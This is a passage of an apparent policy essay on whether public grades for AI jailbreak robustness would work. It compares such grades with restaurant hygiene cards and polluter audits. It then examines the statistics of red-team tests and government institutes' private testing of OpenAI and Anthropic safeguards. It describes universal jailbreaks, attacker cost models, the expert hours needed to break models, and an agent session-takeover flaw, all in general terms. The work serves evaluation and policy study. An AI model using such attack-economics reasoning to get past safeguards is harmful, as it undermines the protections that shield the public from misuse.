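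Both experiments used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and the instructions shaped much of the behaviour. The results still suggest that an AI agent that shops on price may ignore a robustness grade unless its owner tells it to consider the grade. This risk would grow if, as Erlei and Meub expect, people delegate more of their buying to AI agents.

### Grades in restaurant windows

The most famous field study of disclosure concerns restaurants in Los Angeles County. Inspectors had been visiting restaurant kitchens for years when a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens in November 1997. In January 1998 the county began to issue a card after each inspection, with an A for 90 or more points out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants had to display the card in the window if their city had adopted the rule, and most cities did within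 a year.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) matched inspection results with sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7 percent for those with an A and 0.7 percent for those with a B, and fell by about 1 percent for those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A added nearly $15,000 in annual revenue. Inspection scores rose by an average of 4.4 points, after adjusting for changes in the scoring rules.

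The change was sudden and the timing of inspections was random, so restaurants that already had a card could be compared with similar ones still waiting. The study shows that a simple grade can turn a hidden quality into a reputational asset within months. However, diners had a strong personal reason to care, because they were the ones at risk of food poisoning.

In cities that had not yet made display compulsory, restaurants received a grade card but could choose not to show it. Their inspection scores rose by 3.25 points, nearly as much as in cities where display was compulsory, although Jin and Leslie warn that owners may have been preparing for the rule to reach them. Diners in these cities did not clearly avoid restaurants with a low grade or no card on display. Jin and Leslie attribute this to press reports that display was compulsory, which led people to assume that a restaurant without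 a card had not yet been inspected.

Grossman's argument that sellers will reveal everything requires buyers to assume the worst when a seller discloses nothing. Diners apparently did not, even though the product was familiar and the grading scale had only three letters. Buyers of AI systems may also fail to assume the worst when a developer withholds a bad red-teaming report.

The grades also changed how inspectors behaved. The distribution of scores was smooth before the cards were introduced, but afterwards it had a sharp spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Some owners may have aimed for just 90, but Jin and Leslie think it more likely that inspectors overlooked a violation to spare a restaurant a B. These inspectors worked for the county, so a public salary does not guarantee strictness. According to the Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules,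 the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent at the programme's start to 83 percent by 2003. When so many restaurants have an A, the grade can expose the bad ones but does little to show diners which of the others is cleanest.

### Did the grades make anyone healthier?

Higher scores could reflect cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital records. They compared admissions for food-related digestive illness in Los Angeles with admissions in the rest of California and with admissions for digestive illnesses not caused by food. Mandatory grade cards appeared to reduce food-related admissions by 20 percent.

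Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this result does not hold with better data and methods. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state in the years before the cards, and illness fell sharply across the region in 1998. When they ran the same analysis on neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit. They also faulted the original analysis for leaving out the most common foodborne pathogen after salmonella.

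In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they reported that the fall was pronounced only relative to the centre and north of the state, and was statistically insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. The southern counties are the more convincing comparison because the salmonella outbreak occurred in the south, so the 20 percent figure is unreliable.

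The critics have not shown that the cards did nothing for health. A few outbreaks cause the vast majority of hospital admissions, and Ho and colleagues found that study designs which properly guard against false positives cannot detect even a substantial effect. This problem will be worse for AI safeguards because serious attacks that depend on a jailbreak are presumably much rarer than food poisoning, and nobody keeps a comparable register of them. Researchers may be able to show that published tests raise scores or shift sales long before they can show that the tests prevent harm.

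### Where people see the grade, and what reputation does without one

The Los Angeles card hung at the door, where people decide whether to go in. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, tested the effect of posting hygiene scores on Yelp, where people also choose restaurants. Posting the scores reduced purchase intentions by 12 percent for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. A prominent alert, shown only for the worst restaurants, reduced them by a further 9 percent. Restaurants that had received an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

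The alert used the same threshold that already defined a low score, so it mainly made existing information more prominent. A robustness result may therefore have much less effect in an appendix to a technical report than next to a model's price.

Reputation gave some restaurants a reason to stay clean even before hygiene grade cards were introduced. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain created such an incentive, and that reputational incentives varied in strength with how many customers in an area came back regularly. Franchised branches, however, tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. The grade cards still improved hygiene significantly, and Jin and Leslie concluded that reputation may be a poor substitute for full information.

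Large AI developers resemble restaurant chains in that one scandal can damage everything they sell, so they have some reason to maintain safeguards even without outside tests. But the restaurant evidence suggests that this incentive is not enough, even though diners who fall ill may suspect the restaurant.

### Auditors and seals that sellers pay for

County inspectors do not depend on restaurants for their income, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on how this arrangement affected the audits. Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. This is the same pattern as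 the spike at 90 in Los Angeles, but so widespread that Duflo and colleagues call the system largely corrupted.

For a randomly selected group of plants, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully and falsely passed a much smaller share of plants as compliant. The plants also reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it cannot show how much of the effect came from central payment and how much from the repeat measurements.

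Gujarat may be a closer parallel to jailbreak robustness than Los Angeles is. Factory smoke harms neighbours rather than the people who buy the factory's cloth or chemicals, so customers had little reason to reward a clean plant. The audits mattered because a regulator used them. Better information about AI safeguards could likewise reduce harm even if customers never read it, provided that some authority sets a standard and acts on the results.

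A developer that hires its own red team, sets the time limit and approves the final report has an arrangement much like that of the Gujarat plants. But a plant manager gains little from an honest audit, whereas an AI developer may badly want to know about a weakness before attackers find it. Testers paid by the developer can therefore be very useful for improving a model and still be a poor source of public assurance. The conflict of interest arises mainly in deciding what to tell customers and governments.

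Sellers can also choose whether to seek a certificate, and a lenient one can end up indicating lower quality. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman used separate data on site safety to compare websites with and without a privacy seal sold by the company TRUSTe. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. TRUSTe did little to verify how applicants behaved, so the seal was easy to get, and it was most attractive to sites that had trouble winning trust in other ways. A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and was a mildly positive sign of trustworthiness.

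Edelman's comparison shows that dubious sites were more likely to obtain the seal, not that the seal made any site behave worse. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's case for pass marks depends on bad sellers failing the test. An easy jailbreak test could likewise attract developers with poor safety records, since they have the most to gain from a badge.

### What an attacker changes

Several features of the successful schemes are easy to copy. A cloud marketplace could show a robustness grade beside each model's price, as Yelp did with hygiene scores. Testers can check a released model unannounced by buying ordinary access, although a developer may block accounts it catches attacking the model. Government institutes do not depend on developers' fees, though they may need developers' cooperation to get access to a model before its release.

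The buyer's personal stake is much harder to reproduce. The 5.7 percent revenue gain from an A grade in Los Angeles measures what diners would pay to protect their own health, and it provides almost no evidence of what a company would pay to protect strangers.

Unlike restaurant kitchens, safeguards also face attackers who look for weaknesses that a test leaves out. A Los Angeles inspector worked from a fixed list, deducting five points for food at the wrong temperature, three for signs of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet. A restaurant that corrects everything on the list is safer, because the hazards in a kitchen don't adapt to the inspection. A developer can earn a perfect score on a well-known test and still not be safe from attackers, because they can switch to methods the test doesn't cover.

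In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie warned of a milder form of this problem in health insurance, where health maintenance organisations might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria did not suit them. The usual remedy in security is to keep changing the test, but two models tested in different months may then have faced different attacks, which makes their grades harder to compare. Hygiene inspectors do not have to choose between a test that is fair to everyone and one that still works.

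Publishing the evidence is also more dangerous for jailbreak tests than for restaurant inspections. A county can safely publish every violation its inspectors find, and a sceptical diner can read the list. A tester who explains exactly how an attack worked may help others repeat it. Customers will therefore often see a grade without some of the evidence behind it, and they have to trust the tester more than a diner has to trust the county. This makes the Gujarat findings about who chooses and pays the auditor especially relevant.

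Finally, a public grade steers attackers toward the models that careful customers avoid. When diners avoid a restaurant with a C, fewer fall ill, even if the kitchen stays dirty. But a model with weak safeguards is just as dangerous when careful companies avoid it, and attackers can use the poor grade to find it. Disclosure then reduces harm only if it leads the developer to improve or withdraw the model. Lost sales might achieve that, but only if the developer depends on customers who care about the grade.

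## What a finite number of attacks can show about the worst case

Testers can't try every possible jailbreak, unlike a hygiene inspector, who can check every item on the county's list. They try a sample of attacks and draw conclusions about the rest. Simple arithmetic limits how much they can conclude, and published conclusions often go beyond that limit.

### What a thousand failures rule out

Suppose a tester picks n attacks at random from a large pool and all of them fail. If a share p of the pool works, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5 percent and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound on the share of attacks that work:

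p ≈ 3/n.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983. If 1,000 attacks all fail, the rule's 95 percent upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.3 percent.

For their ranking, Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 random attacks from a pool of more than 100 million, made by combining 67 mostly public techniques. For two of the models, none of the 1,000 was a universal jailbreak, but a pool of 100 million could still contain up to 300,000 (0.3 percent). At that rate, a random searcher would need about 333 tries on average to find one, though about one searcher in four would succeed within the first 100. The test is therefore fairly informative about how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak by chance, but almost useless for showing that none exists.

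The bound applies only to attackers who choose at random from the pool. A skilled attacker may need far fewer tries than it suggests. Testing expert-guided attacks as well only partly solves this. Timm and colleagues ran 500 such attacks, but a single experienced red-teamer specified all of them. If all 500 fail, the tester still cannot claim a bound of 3/500 for experts in general, because another expert might have chosen different attacks.

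Finding rare weaknesses requires very large tests. Kaur calculated how often a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, would find no failures in a model that sometimes fails.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts find nothing | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |
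| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A test in which no attack succeeds is strong evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. Kaur argues that this limitation doesn't make such tests worthless, and asks developers to state which failure rates their test could have detected, but rare failures are the ones that matter for worst-case robustness.

### Why success rates mislead

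Suppose 1.4 percent of attempts succeed against one model and 5.7 percent against another, so the first looks four times as robust. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the success rate per attempt. That chance would reach one half after about 50 attempts on the first model and about 12 on the second. A patient person could make the roughly 40 extra attempts in an afternoon, and a script could make them much faster.

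The number of tries can matter more than the attack method. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study in which a new attack method succeeded on 89 percent of requests and an older one on 31 percent. The new method had 392 tries at each request, and the older one had only one. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success on each try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older Meta model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the model set to give highly varied answers. The model complied at least once with 83 percent of the requests. Some of these successes were not safeguard failures, because many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

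Real attempts are also not independent. A success rate of 1.4 percent could mean that every request has a 1.4 percent chance of succeeding on each try, or that 14 requests in 1,000 always succeed and the rest never do. After 50 tries at each request, about half the requests would have succeeded at least once in the first case, but still only 14 in 1,000 in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they made two models' answers more random. The average success rate per try stayed near 20 percent at most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose.

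Attacks in a test are often variations on a few ideas, so the test is less informative than its size suggests. Kaur borrows a correction from survey statistics that divides the number of attacks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of variants per idea and ρ is how strongly the results of those variants agree. If a tester writes 40 templates and rewords each 25 times, and ρ is 0.1, the 1,000 attacks give about as much information as 294 independent ones. If none of them succeeds, the upper bound is then about 1 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide.

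Human attackers also learn as they go. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, Kaur considers the whole sequence one trial. A second trial would require another person to start from scratch.

One campaign by a good team can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a team breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence on whether a model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. But if the team breaks 85 percent of acceptable models instead of 10 percent, even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one did before. Readers of a red-teaming report therefore need to know how often the same team succeeds against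 models of known quality. Kaur found that developers almost never report this.

When strong testers eventually break every model, only the effort they needed can tell a buyer which model is better.

### Rates, hours and dollars

Testers measure robustness in three main units, and each one assumes something different about the attacker.

| Unit | What testers measure | Assumption about the attacker |
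|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts, or of harmful requests, that obtain the blocked help | Uses the same mix of attacks as the testers and makes the same number of tries |
| Expert hours | Working time until skilled people find a jailbreak | Has similar skills, tools and access, and has to find the jailbreak himself |
| Dollars | Expected spending until a search finds a jailbreak | Can buy the same tools and searches in the same way |

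Cost comes closest to what a buyer or regulator wants to know. A regulator can compare it with what a lone criminal or a terrorist group could afford, and a buyer can compare it across models. A success rate allows these comparisons only if they also know how quickly and cheaply an attacker can retry. Hours are nearly as useful, and multiplying them by a wage gives a cost, but an hour of a leading specialist's time is hard to compare with a beginner's.

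AISI has taken a similar view of what tests are for. In May 2025 it asked which measurements and thresholds would let developers and governments base decisions about releasing a model on safeguard tests. As an answer, it proposed *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues. The paper describes a hypothetical developer that connects red-teaming to such decisions by estimating how much effort it takes to evade its safeguards, then entering that estimate into a model of the risk from misuse.

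Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak by imagining an attacker on a budget. The attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on eight harmful requests and drops it unless it works on at least half. He then tests the remaining candidates on about a hundred requests each and stops at the first candidate that seems to work on at least three quarters of them. The estimate is his average spending, corrected for near-identical candidates.

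The estimate depends heavily on the imagined attacker's strategy. For one model's cybersecurity safeguards, it was $581 for an attacker who screens candidates first and about $6,200 for one who fully tests each candidate. Timm and colleagues present the figures mainly as a comparison of difficulty, because the models ranked in the same order under every setting they tried. The figures also exclude the time or money a real attacker would need to build the toolkit, which the imagined attacker already has.

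A dollar figure has two further weaknesses. It includes the price of using the model, so a developer could raise the measured cost of a jailbreak by raising its prices, without improving its safeguards. It also describes only the first attacker's costs, since the next attacker pays almost nothing once someone posts a working jailbreak online.

### What a good result can miss

Most large tests use static attacks, because running the same attacks on every model is cheap and fair, but attackers can adapt. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, warns that widely used benchmarks understate the risk from attackers who keep revising their attempts, since each test consists of a single message. Timm and colleagues omitted adaptive attacks because of the cost, but note that they can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. Static tests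 are therefore likely to overstate robustness most for the models at the top of a ranking.

A large test produces too many answers for people to read, so software decides which attacks succeeded, and it makes mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated test that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that simple graders that look for telltale words catch about 90 percent of real successes but also flag about 30 percent of harmless answers. If 10 answers in 1,000 are real successes, such a grader will flag about 9 of them along with about 297 harmless ones.

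Timm and colleagues used a much better grader, which wrongly flagged only 2.3 percent of harmless answers in a check against human labels but missed 23.6 percent of real successes. If it misses them evenly, a jailbreak that works on 90 percent of requests will score about 69 percent, below the 75 percent threshold for a universal jailbreak. They acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks. The check also included no real jailbreaks of the two most resistant models in the sample, so the grader's miss rate on those models is unknown. If a grader catches only half of all universal jailbreaks, 1,000 apparent failures leave an upper bound of 0.6 percent instead of 0.3.

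Comparisons between models are less reliable when the grader's errors differ from one model to the next. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models and the grader is 80 percent accurate on both. The grader tends to miss successes on the first model and to count failures as successes on the second, so the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent. A developer could therefore rank below a rival even if their safeguards are equally good.

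Results also go out of date as attacks and safeguards change, so each one applies only to the version the testers attacked, on the day they attacked it. The same model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different classes of customer, so a bank that buys it through a cloud provider may get a version the testers did not attack. For this reason, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting separately on each major version of the service.

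A model's robustness to jailbreaks in one domain is weak evidence of its robustness in another. Under random search, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in biology for two models, but the same models' safeguards in the other four domains would cost between about $100 and $600 to break. A developer could truthfully advertise only its biology result, but a buyer worried about cyberattacks would learn little from it.

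### Two attempts at better practice

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, asks developers to follow five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which attackers they are meant to stop.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that keep dangerous users out altogether and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with third parties either collecting it or assessing what the developer has collected.
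4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were good enough at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasoning with outsiders for criticism.

The first step helps most in interpreting a result, because a thousand failed attacks mean little until the developer says which attackers it was trying to stop. The fourth step treats expiry as normal. But the developer still chooses the requirements and decides whether it has met them, so it could set itself an easy target and still follow all five steps.

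In a February 2026 statement, the industry consortium MLCommons (2026) complained that testers often rely on informal collections of attacks. As a result, organisations test against different attacks and cannot easily justify their selection to an auditor or regulator. *JailbreakBench* (2024) had already reported that researchers calculated costs and success rates in incomparable ways and often withheld what others would need to repeat their work.

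Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, write that, as a consequence, well-publicised attacks dominate the collections and less familiar kinds get little attention. They also write that if a model's score improves from one year to the next, nobody can be sure whether its safeguards got better or the attacks changed.

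Their remedy is to classify attacks by how they manipulate the model, with a rule that puts each attack in exactly one category. Testers then sample from every category, generate the attacks with documented code, and measure each model with and without them. They also check the grader separately on each kind of attack, because a grader that is accurate on average can still consistently misjudge one kind. Contributors to the method include employees of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell models that such a benchmark might grade. Fixed rules for choosing attacks are valuable partly because they make it harder to pick attacks that make a model look good.

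MLCommons has been cautious about naming models. An earlier version of its benchmark tested 39 systems, but MLCommons removed their names from the results, so nobody could use the results to choose between products. The February 2026 release contained no scores. Maple and colleagues explained that they had not yet measured the grader's reliability for each kind of attack, and that publishing comparisons before doing so could mislead people.

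The method also gives up some realism to make tests repeatable. It covers single-message attacks and leaves out long conversations, attacks in other languages and attacks that reach the model through outside tools. Maple and colleagues withhold the exact prompts to avoid helping attackers, so only approved auditors and participants could repeat a test in full. A careful classification can show which known kinds of attack a test has neglected, but it has no category for attacks nobody has invented yet.

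### A floor and a ranking

*Certified Uncertain*, a September 2026 essay by Depp published by the advocacy group Committee for Justice, argues that no finite test can certify an evolving AI system as safe, and that governments should therefore not require developers to pass one before release. The premise is correct, but a minimum standard can still do some good by blocking the release of models that testers can easily break. Depp's other objections, such as the burden of compliance on small companies, do not depend on what tests can prove.

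A well-designed test can establish a floor, such as the average number of tries a random search of a given pool would need, or the number of hours a particular team spent without success. It can also rank models, as long as testers use the same attacks, number of tries and grader on all of them at about the same time. Large differences between models will usually remain despite the errors described above. Timm and colleagues estimated costs that varied more than a hundredfold between models, too large a difference for a somewhat biased grader to produce.

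The ranking is least informative about the top models. Timm and colleagues give the same floor of about $14,200 for every model and domain in which they found no universal jailbreak. The figure comes from the rule of three and reflects how far they searched, so it cannot show which of two unbroken models is more robust. To tell them apart, testers need attacks strong enough to break at least one.

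## Tests by government institutes and other evaluators with private access

Attacks that strong are easier to build with the developer's help. AISI and CAISI test safeguards with access that ordinary customers and criminals don't have. They probably hold some of the best evidence on how well leading models resist jailbreaks, but much of it never reaches the people who buy those models.

### How a private test works

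Both institutes work through voluntary agreements with the companies. In 2024, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, announced the first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. It said its testers planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account of what followed. In May 2025, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, before the company released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers received prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. They could read the reasoning of the monitor, an AI system that checks conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI also switched off some protections so the testers could study the others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

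The teams then worked in cycles in which AISI looked for universal jailbreaks and reported what it found, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. They met about once a week, and AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of its classifiers. AISI also found faults that a test of the model alone would have missed, because they lay in how OpenAI had configured its products. These faults let harmful content through without triggering moderation.

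Anthropic gave both institutes versions of its models at every level of protection, from none to full, along with the scores its classifiers assigned to each attempt. A tester can build an attack against the unprotected model and then adapt it to get past one defence after another. The tester can also compare a jailbroken model's answers with the unprotected model's to check whether the jailbreak made the model less competent, as some do. When government testers built a universal jailbreak that evaded detection, Anthropic redesigned its safeguard architecture instead of just blocking that attack.

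This much help makes the testers faster than a real attacker of equal skill would be. A real attacker also risks getting caught, and the number of hours a tester needed doesn't reflect that risk. According to OpenAI, AISI thought by the end of the 2025 work that anyone developing a universal attack on the full system would set off so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably notice and ban the account.

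CAISI's best-documented finding at OpenAI was an attack on ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI combined two flaws into an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an outsider take over the user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Customers have a reason to care about this kind of attack because, unlike most jailbreaks, it harms them.

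Governments fund both institutes. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, puts AISI's staff at about 100 and its government funding at £360 million, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

### What the testers found

By December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works across a range of malicious requests, but gives no percentage for that range. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have supplied.

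Every model failed, so the useful information is how long each one took to jailbreak. The figures below come from the Trends Report, a talk by AISI's red-team leader (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*), and the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model.

| Model | Kind of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
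| Unnamed model | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| A single unnamed model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyber misuse | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Cyber misuse | Often "within hours", in every round of testing |

AISI's best-known number, a 40-fold rise in the effort needed to break a model's safeguards, comes from the first two rows. It compares two tests that AISI chose as an example of progress. The 10 minutes were also a special case, because the tester only had to find and apply an attack that was already public, whereas the second model required a new one. A developer could have produced much of the increase just by blocking the attacks circulating at the time. That would still be progress, since most would-be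 attackers can't invent a new jailbreak, but it is weaker evidence that a model resists those who can.

Seven hours is also not very long. At an illustrative wage of $150 an hour, breaking the second model would cost about $1,050, and breaking the first would cost $25. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did, and few criminals could hire one of those experts at any wage. But a well-funded group with a skilled member could easily afford this.

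If the same people need five hours to get a model's help with biological misuse and 10 minutes to get its help with something else, neither their talent nor the company's general competence can explain the difference. Davies attributes it to companies' decision to guard against a narrow set of requests especially well. He adds that this is why outsiders find the state of jailbreaking so hard to follow. A system card can accurately describe strong safeguards on launch day while people on social media post real toxic answers from the same model.

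Companies differ widely too. Davies said recent models from some developers took about 30 minutes to break, while those from others took about five hours. AISI reports that basic, publicly available jailbreaks still worked on some systems. Models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download were especially hard to defend, because users can cheaply train away their refusals and switch off any extra filters.

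These differences matter for reputation only if they reflect what developers do. AISI thinks they mostly do, and that safeguards are strong where a company has put effort and money into them. It used data from a public attack competition to test one rival explanation, that more capable models are harder to fool. Models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097), so capability is unlikely to explain a 40-fold difference. This result doesn't show directly that spending is the cause, and AISI published no figures on what each company spent, but the gap between domains on a single model also supports AISI's view.

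Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". Attackers improve along with defenders, so two safeguards that each took seven hours to break, a year apart, may be quite different. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a tool could reduce the human hours a test takes even if the safeguards are no weaker.

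### Two OpenAI models in 2026

The results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are the most informative public ones, because they name the model and the tester.

AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks that take the model many steps. This is presumably the result The Star carried in May 2026, when it described AISI's team getting hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave AISI to check had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked, and its test doesn't show how well the product on sale resists the jailbreak.

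OpenAI and AISI put GPT-5.6 through several rounds of attack and repair, and AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, seemingly without reducing its abilities. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

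The same system card contains much more reassuring results from other tests. OpenAI ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of processor time. With the best attack it found, the model initially solved 10 percent of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark while the safeguards were running. After further fixes, it solved none. Four private red-teaming organisations tested the model for more than a month with unusually deep access, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch.

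Someone who read only those results would probably conclude, mistakenly, that the safeguards had held. A success rate of zero after a fix means that one known attack no longer works, but AISI's result shows that a skilled team could still find another within hours. This is a strong argument for letting more than one outside team test a model, and for publishing what each team found instead of a statement that the developer has addressed it all.

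### Results without names

The Trends Report was the AI Security Institute's (AISI) first public assessment of this kind. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The UK government's reasons for publishing included transparency, public understanding and trust.

But AISI's stated aim was to illustrate trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers", and it did not name the models whose safeguards it timed itself breaking. Readers learn that the time needed to break a model rose from 10 minutes to seven hours, but not which company made the more resistant model. If the two models came from different companies, the increase may reflect a difference between developers as much as an improvement over time.

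This information is useful to a minister deciding whether safeguards deserve more attention, or to an engineer who wants to know whether the problem is hopeless, but it is almost useless to a customer. A bank that reads the report learns that one company's safeguards last 30 minutes and another's last five hours, but not which company it is paying. Like Akerlof's used-car buyers, it can't tell the better product from the worse one, so the stronger developer gets no credit for its work and the weaker one keeps its customers' confidence.

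The most quotable finding, that AISI has jailbroken every model it tested, may even make this worse. People who remember only that may decide that all safeguards are equally bad and that there is no point in paying for better ones.

AISI shares private results with parts of the British government and with the companies concerned. This gives a developer some reason to do well on the tests even if its other customers never learn the results, because the officials who see them may one day regulate the developer or buy from it.

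### What developers choose to quote

In September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with the institutes, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a short post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, that referred readers to the two companies' websites for the details. NIST did the same on behalf of CAISI. The companies that were tested therefore wrote the public account of the tests.

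Those accounts were surprisingly candid. Both companies admitted to serious weaknesses, and Anthropic described several in some detail. But the accounts focused on problems that had already been fixed, and neither company gave a figure that a buyer could compare with a rival's, such as how long the testers needed to succeed before and after the fixes.

OpenAI has also changed what it quotes from one model to the next, giving an exact time for GPT-5.5 and a vague one for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6. It cites internal and external testing, but the summary names no outside tester of the safeguards. In a separate post, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6.

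That may be a large improvement, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models should do badly on it. If the 91.5 and 59 percent come from that set or a similar one, the choice of prompts accounts for some of the gap. OpenAI took two precautions. It drew half the prompts from an attacking system it had not used in training Astra, and it also ran adaptive attacks, counting the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt within a given budget. The adaptive test is much closer to measuring worst-case robustness, and Astra improved on it as well. Both tests left out the classifiers that protect the product customers use.

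Anthropic reported in the launch document for a later model, Fable 5.1, that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This differs from finding no universal jailbreak, and its meaning depends on the threshold for "critical". For the original Fable 5, Anthropic relayed CAISI's opinion that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but gave no figure.

A buyer choosing between the two companies therefore has a figure in hours from one, a severity rating from the other, and praise from a government agency. The safeguard scores in OpenAI's system cards compare its new models with its own older ones, so they can show that OpenAI is improving by its own measure but not whether it is ahead of other companies.

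OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing that AISI broke GPT-5.6 in every round, since the result was unflattering and the public would not otherwise have known about it. Some bad results evidently get published even when developers choose what to disclose. But readers can't tell which results are missing, and a developer whose model lasted 30 minutes has much less reason to mention it than one whose model lasted six hours.

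### Do institutes name foreign models more freely?

CAISI has been willing to publish jailbreak results for Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that a common jailbreaking technique got a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to comply with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, but it concerned the model's hacking abilities, which AISI said trailed those of the leading American models.

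The institutes can appear to protect companies from friendly countries and expose the rest. CAISI has a reason to favor American companies, since NIST describes CAISI's scientists as working to protect American AI innovations and assist American developers. The American companies' partnerships also let them fix many weaknesses before anyone published them, which a company without a partnership can't do.

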